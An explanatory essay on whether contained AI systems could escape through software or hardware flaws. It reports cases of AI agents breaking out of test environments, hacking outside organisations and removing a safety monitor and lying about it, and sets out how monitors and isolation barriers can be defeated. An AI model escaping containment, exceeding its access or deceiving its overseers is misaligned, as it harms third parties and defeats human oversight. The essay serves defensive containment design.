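Apple's M5 chip checks in hardware that programs use memory properly, which makes software errors harder to exploit. In April 2026, researchers at the security company Calif got past this protection with help from Mythos Preview. According to MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026), they used the model to write code that linked two macOS flaws to give a program higher privileges.

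The flaws were in the operating system, so the case is evidence that a hardware defence may not protect faulty software, but only weak evidence about whether an AI can exploit the physics of a chip.

Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يكشف ثغرات خطيرة في أنظمة "آبل* (2026) reports that Calif's experts and Mythos worked together for about five days, and that the experts had to step in at several stages. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, thought Mythos could clearly reproduce documented attacks but had not yet shown that it could invent entirely new methods. Michał Zalewski, a security researcher who reviewed the results, agreed.

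Duong's view seems to conflict with Lee's account of an exploit that used an unpublished technique, but the two may mean different things by a new method. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview relied on well-understood techniques, even though it found new flaws and combined them in new ways. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. The hardware equivalent is the ability to produce a variant of a known attack. All of these results involve kinds of attack that human researchers would have recognised.

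### A flaw that didn't lead to an escape

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor. The flaw let a program inside a virtual machine overwrite some of the host's memory. The developers had used a memory-safe language, but software that deals directly with hardware sometimes has to handle raw memory addresses, and the flaw was in code that did this.

The model could not turn this flaw into a working exploit. It also found many flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an attacker corrupt the kernel's memory, a large number of them from across a network. Even after several thousand scans, it could not exploit any of those over the network, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It exploited kernel flaws only when it could already run code on the machine.

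These failures are a reason not to count every flaw in a containment system as a means of escape. Carlini and colleagues say the flaw in the monitor would easily crash the host, but taking control of the host is much harder than crashing it, as is also true with Rowhammer.

The failure to escape the virtual machine is also only one result from a model released in April 2026. In the Trail of Bits test, a model did escape from a virtual machine through software flaws, so current AI can escape at least some virtual machines.

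### Searching code and searching chips

An AI finds flaws by searching, and software is unusually easy to search. The table compares a typical search for software flaws with one for hardware flaws.

| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can study | Source code, or at least the complete compiled program | Manuals, research papers and measurements |
| Sign of a flaw | Often a crash | Often a slight change in timing, or an error that may not recur |
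| Cost of a failed attempt | Usually minutes, on a copy | Sometimes hours, on a real machine |
| Differences between targets | None between copies of the same version | Manufacturing differences even between chips of the same design |

The first difference is smaller for some targets than for others. Mythos Preview succeeded against Windows without source code, which suggests that an AI doesn't need a designer's view of a system to attack it. But a compiled program contains every instruction the computer carries out, so a patient reader can work out what it does. A chip comes with no equivalent description, so an AI would have to rely on measurements, as the human teams did with NVIDIA's cards.

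The logic-bug study suggests that this could matter a great deal, because its most successful methods, reading code and reasoning about it, are mostly unavailable for a private chip design. Fuzzing found nothing from the code alone in that study, but similar automated searches have produced several of the known attacks on processors and memory. Some of the AI's greatest strengths in software may therefore be of limited use with hardware unless the design is public, as it is for some RISC-V processors.

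Clear signs of success have made an AI's findings in software much easier to trust. Programmers have tools that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. When Anthropic used one to check 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all of them were real. Xiao and colleagues likewise set up their Windows machine to crash immediately after a memory error. An AI that measures a processor has no such tool. If one read takes slightly longer than another, the cause could be a leak, a background task or a mistake in the test.

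However, AI no longer depends on crashes to find software flaws. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, an automated system that the security company Palo Alto Networks ran on 3,915 open-source projects. In two months it reported 14,090 flaws, 92% of them of types that don't cause a crash. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the total. Together with the logic-bug study, the result still suggests that models can find flaws from subtler signs, at least when they can read the code and know what it is supposed to do.

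The cost of repetition is probably the largest difference. For the Firefox patches, Xiao and colleagues ran each of three models 50 times on each of 18 flaws, which makes 2,700 runs, and every run could start from a clean copy. In ExploitGym, the model could ask for a fresh copy of the target whenever it broke the old one. By contrast, matching the thousand attempts on OpenBSD with experiments as long as the GPUHammer team's 30-hour tests would take one graphics card:

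1,000 × 30 hours = 30,000 hours ≈ 3.4 years

A laboratory with 50 cards could finish in 25 days, and a better method such as GPUThor's could be much faster. A hardware search is therefore practical for a company that wants to test its own chips with AI. It is harder for a contained AI, which may have only a few machines.

A contained AI can also practise software attacks in private. If it can run code, it may be able to build a copy of the operating system inside its sandbox and test an exploit there before trying the real target. It can't build a copy of the chip, so it has to test hardware attacks on the actual one, in the machine its developers are watching. Using the actual chip does help with faults that differ from one chip to the next.

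### Which defences would slow an AI down?

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible from those that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and many copies can work at once. The distinction is useful, but some defences are hard to classify. They count the random placement of the kernel's data as the first kind, but several of their model's exploits got around it by using a second flaw that revealed the addresses.

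Many defences against hardware attacks work by making the attack tedious. Blurred clocks in browsers and NVIDIA's secret memory layout, for example, mostly force an attacker to take more measurements. Improvements in AI are most likely to weaken this kind of defence, and the falling cost of software exploits is a reason to expect hardware exploits to become cheaper too. But when an attack depends on a slow leak or a rare memory error, the physics of the chip limits its speed. An AI can't change that by working harder, though it may find a better method.

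Other defences, such as keeping passwords off the AI's machine or giving its sandbox no graphics processor, don't rely on the attacker giving up. The software results give no reason to think that a more capable model would get around either defence by attacking the same hardware, though it might find a flaw in the software that connects one machine to another.

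## If software is easier to break, when does hardware matter?

An AI that could attack hardware might never need to, because it could already have escaped through a software flaw, a configuration error or a person. The argument has four steps:

1. A contained AI needs only one way out.
2. Software, configurations and people are usually easier to exploit than the physics of a chip.
3. An AI able to exploit the physics could exploit the easier targets too.
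4. So it would have escaped before it had any use for a hardware attack.

There is good evidence that software and people are easier targets than hardware. Spies crossed air gaps with USB drives, and the model in the Trail of Bits test gave up on hardware and used software flaws. An AI good at hardware attacks would plausibly also be good at software attacks, since most hardware attacks end with work on software, such as finding the operating system's page tables.

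But the conclusion follows only if the machine has an easier way out. Even if the argument is right and developers should fix their software first, an escape through hardware might still take only the skills of a good engineer.

### An escape through approved software

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit-writing tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for solutions to the tasks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that OpenAI had approved. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet.

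According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents noticed that their server had a recently announced Linux flaw, looked up an exploit, adapted it to the machine and took control. This was the software equivalent of adapting a published hardware attack. The report describes no hardware attack at any stage.

After agents overloaded the service early in the month, OpenAI staff fixed the weaknesses they found, and tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight the next day. Fixing known flaws evidently does little good if an AI can still reach complicated software with other flaws.

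The staff on call also misjudged the situation. A security tool had flagged unusual activity on 27 June, but they advised, without any persuasion from the agents, that there was no need to stop the test.

All this fits the argument that agents would attack software first. It is weak evidence about whether these agents could have attacked the hardware, because they had no need to.

### Test environments connected by mistake

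Anthropic's models didn't have to break out, because their test environment was connected to the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

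SC Media counts six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access, or about one run in 23,500. The rate is low, but a company that runs so many tests should expect rare failures. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic didn't discover it until July.

Once online, the models used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords, to get into other organisations' computers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). They needed no technique to get out of their own environment, so better processors or memory chips would have made no difference.

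Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. That case is evidence about how a model may use a connection, but not about whether it can escape containment.

### When hardware becomes the weakest layer

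The main counterargument is that developers will eventually close most of the easier ways out. A calculation with invented figures shows how this could change the importance of hardware. It assumes that the three kinds of weakness occur independently.

| | Weak software | Hardened software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable software flaw | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a configuration error | 10% | 0.2% |
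| Chance of a usable hardware attack | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one way out | 55.45% | 1.69% |
| The same, with perfect hardware | 55.00% | 0.70% |

Perfect hardware would hardly reduce the risk while software is weak, but it would remove more than half of the remaining risk once software is hardened, even though the existing hardware is no easier to attack than before.

AI is already helping to harden software. After a model reached the internet through a configuration error in September, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack copies of its own infrastructure. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the work went on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company's AI tools "have secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String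 Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). But the agents may only have run out of flaws they could find, and OpenAI expects future models to find more.

Hardware is usually slower to fix than software. A developer can correct a program and update thousands of servers within days, but a fault in a memory chip may remain until someone replaces the chip. If AI makes software repairs much faster and chips still take years to replace, hardware faults will probably make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

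However, developers keep changing their software. OpenAI warns that new gaps often appear through human error, or through several unrelated changes that are each harmless on their own. A research cluster with no easy way out one week may have one the next. The counterargument is therefore most convincing for small systems that rarely change.

Another reason not to dismiss hardware is that a contained AI, with fewer targets than a human criminal, may keep trying unusual methods on the machine it has. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely than any other to come up there:

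(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of this difference is unsurprising, since an agent that can solve its task doesn't need help. But the difference also suggests that agents without an ordinary solution may persist instead of giving up. If they couldn't escape through software, some might try the hardware.

### Four ways to run a contained AI

Hardware also matters more in some set-ups than in others. The last column of the table gives the least ability an AI might need for a successful hardware attack, judging by published attacks.

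| Set-up | Conditions for a hardware attack | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only oracle | The chips may be vulnerable, but the AI can't run code on them | Discovering a new kind of attack |
| AI running code on a shared machine | Most hold, and other users' secrets may be on the machine | Adapting a published attack if mitigations are missing, otherwise finding a variant |
| AI running code on its own machine, without a network | Most hold, but control of the machine doesn't provide a way out | The same to take over the machine, plus a receiver to reach the outside |
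| Minimal fixed-function system | No outside code, little uninterrupted time, and often fast scrubbing or redundant computers | Discovering a new kind of attack, if one exists |

Recalling a published attack would be enough for an AI to escape only if it had the researchers' code and its machine closely matched the one in the original experiment. This is possible with a common graphics card, but a designer can avoid cards with published exploits.

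For a text-only oracle, people are a bigger danger than hardware. The oracle might talk its operators into releasing it, but persuading one of them to run a useful-looking program would probably be easier, and would let it execute code.

On a shared machine, the type of sandbox affects how much containment depends on the hardware. Containers rely on the host's kernel, whereas the small virtual machines that OpenAI uses have their own kernels and, as The Stack explains, use processor features to separate them from the host. This protects against many software attacks but makes containment depend more on the processor. Two cooperating agents in separate virtual machines may also be able to exchange data through the hardware they share, as OpenAI's agents did when its testers asked them to.

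If an AI has its own machine, no other users' secrets are stored there. Disconnecting the machine from the network also removes the most obvious way out. To send anything outside, the AI would then need a receiver. Noam Brown of OpenAI has pointed out that a neighbouring computer could receive data through its temperature sensors.

For this to help an AI escape, a copy of it or an accomplice would have to control the neighbouring computer, and that computer would need an outside connection. Even then, sending a ten-character password would take ten hours at the fastest rate Choi and colleagues list for heat. Developers can prevent this by keeping contained machines well away from connected ones.

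A **minimal fixed-function system**, such as a satellite controller, has the strongest protection. Even Nethammer, which needs no code on the target, depends on a flood of network messages. The engineer from the 2022 forum discussion pointed out that a network switch can defeat it by limiting the message rate, a normal precaution for systems that must be reliable. But a fixed-function system can't run a large AI model, so its practical use is as a barrier around the computers that do.

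### Barriers that fail for different reasons

The commenter on the 2015 post who defended restricted programming languages also proposed that, when superintelligence seemed near, developers should contain an AI with several overlapping barriers of different kinds. These might include a restricted language, an operating-system sandbox and a network laid out so that the AI's machine has no path to the outside. Even if Rowhammer defeated the sandbox, it could not create the missing physical connection.

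The value of combining barriers depends on whether one flaw can defeat them all. Suppose an AI has to pass three barriers and has a 10% chance of passing each. If those chances are independent, its chance of passing all three is:

0.1³ = 0.001

Now suppose all three barriers run on one processor, and there is a 5% chance that the processor has a flaw that defeats them all. The AI's chance of escape is then at least 5%, or 50 times as high. Another layer of software on the same processor would hardly reduce that chance, but a barrier on a separate machine, preferably with a different type of processor, could reduce it a lot.

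Even after *Rowhammer.js*, the commenter expected restricted languages to stop many attacks, probably most, which is enough to make them useful as one barrier among several.

OpenAI came to a similar view after the July incident. It now wants several independent controls for each security goal, and says nobody should assume any one of them is fully reliable. It runs code it considers high-risk behind two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. A hardware attack that gave an agent control of its server might defeat the inner layer without affecting the outer one.

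The 2015 commenter also argued that monitoring should let a well-built system shut the AI down as soon as an attack began, because Rowhammer took a long time and left evidence in the processor's activity counters. Attacks have since become much faster. A monitor would have a good chance of detecting GPUThor's four-day search for weak cells, but it might react too late to stop the attack's final two minutes.

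OpenAI's September incident shows how late a reaction can be. Diario TI reports that monitoring detected the model's unauthorised internet access in less than 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

Monitors also need protection from the AI they watch. The Vanguard USA reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent doing coding work inside OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. According to Diario TI, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

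A monitor has to read whatever the AI produces, so the engineer from 2022 assumed an attacker might take over the monitor. To limit the damage, the engineer would let it send alerts to a central supervisor only in one fixed format. The monitor would also send a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so the supervisor would quickly notice if it crashed.

This would protect the supervisor much better than the monitor. An attacker who controlled the monitor could keep the regular signal going and send no alerts. The engineer acknowledged this and added that even a monitor nobody had attacked might miss a dangerous AI. The design works best for keeping a failure on one machine from spreading to others.

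### Assuming that the attacker has read everything

A cautious designer assumes that the attacker knows everything researchers have published, and probably how the containment system works. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave its agents source code, configuration details and documents about possible weaknesses before asking them to attack its infrastructure. Some tests began with an agent already outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host machine. These tests help judge hardware attacks because they measure what an agent could do after one succeeded, without anyone having to build the attack first.

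The assumption often overestimates a model. The models in the *uGen* experiment had access to years of published research in training, but rarely made the attacks work without guidance. Protecting against attacks that an AI can't yet carry out costs money and may slow its computer. But underestimating a model could be much worse, and a defence chosen for a model's abilities today might be inadequate for its successor.

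In another way, the assumption is too weak, because it covers only published attacks. Most of the recent successes against mitigated machines used variants that were secret until their discoverers announced them. A designer should therefore also suppose that some unpublished variant works on the machine, and ask what an AI could gain from it. If the AI could steal a password that works elsewhere, the designer can move the password to another computer without knowing how the variant works.

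OpenAI has adopted a demanding version of this standard. It wants the limit on an agent's access to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). A model's instructions don't provide such a limit. SC Media reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even though its reasoning showed it recognised that the systems were real.

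### The cost of isolation

The safest arrangement for an AI that runs code would be a dedicated machine with no network, in a room that blocks radio and sound. AI developers rarely work this way, because it is expensive and inconvenient. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests in Gold's *What went wrong* (2026) that stricter tests might require companies to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in to its network.

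Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting AI data centres would effectively mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said disconnection would also be difficult because thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, using many different tools and outside resources.

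OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", even though the measures fell well short of full isolation.

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The models can still practise browsing and using applications in an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

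This disrupts work much less than an air gap because researchers can still work remotely. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI's system is not completely separate from outside networks, since staff need some connections to run and monitor their experiments. An AI could still look for software flaws in those connections. A hardware attack could also help the AI by revealing a password for one of the connected computers.

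Offline training doesn't keep published attacks from a model either, because the model may already have read about them or could find them in the stored web pages.

The results of OpenAI's own tests are encouraging but limited. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are hard to use or easy to detect may still exist. OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be.
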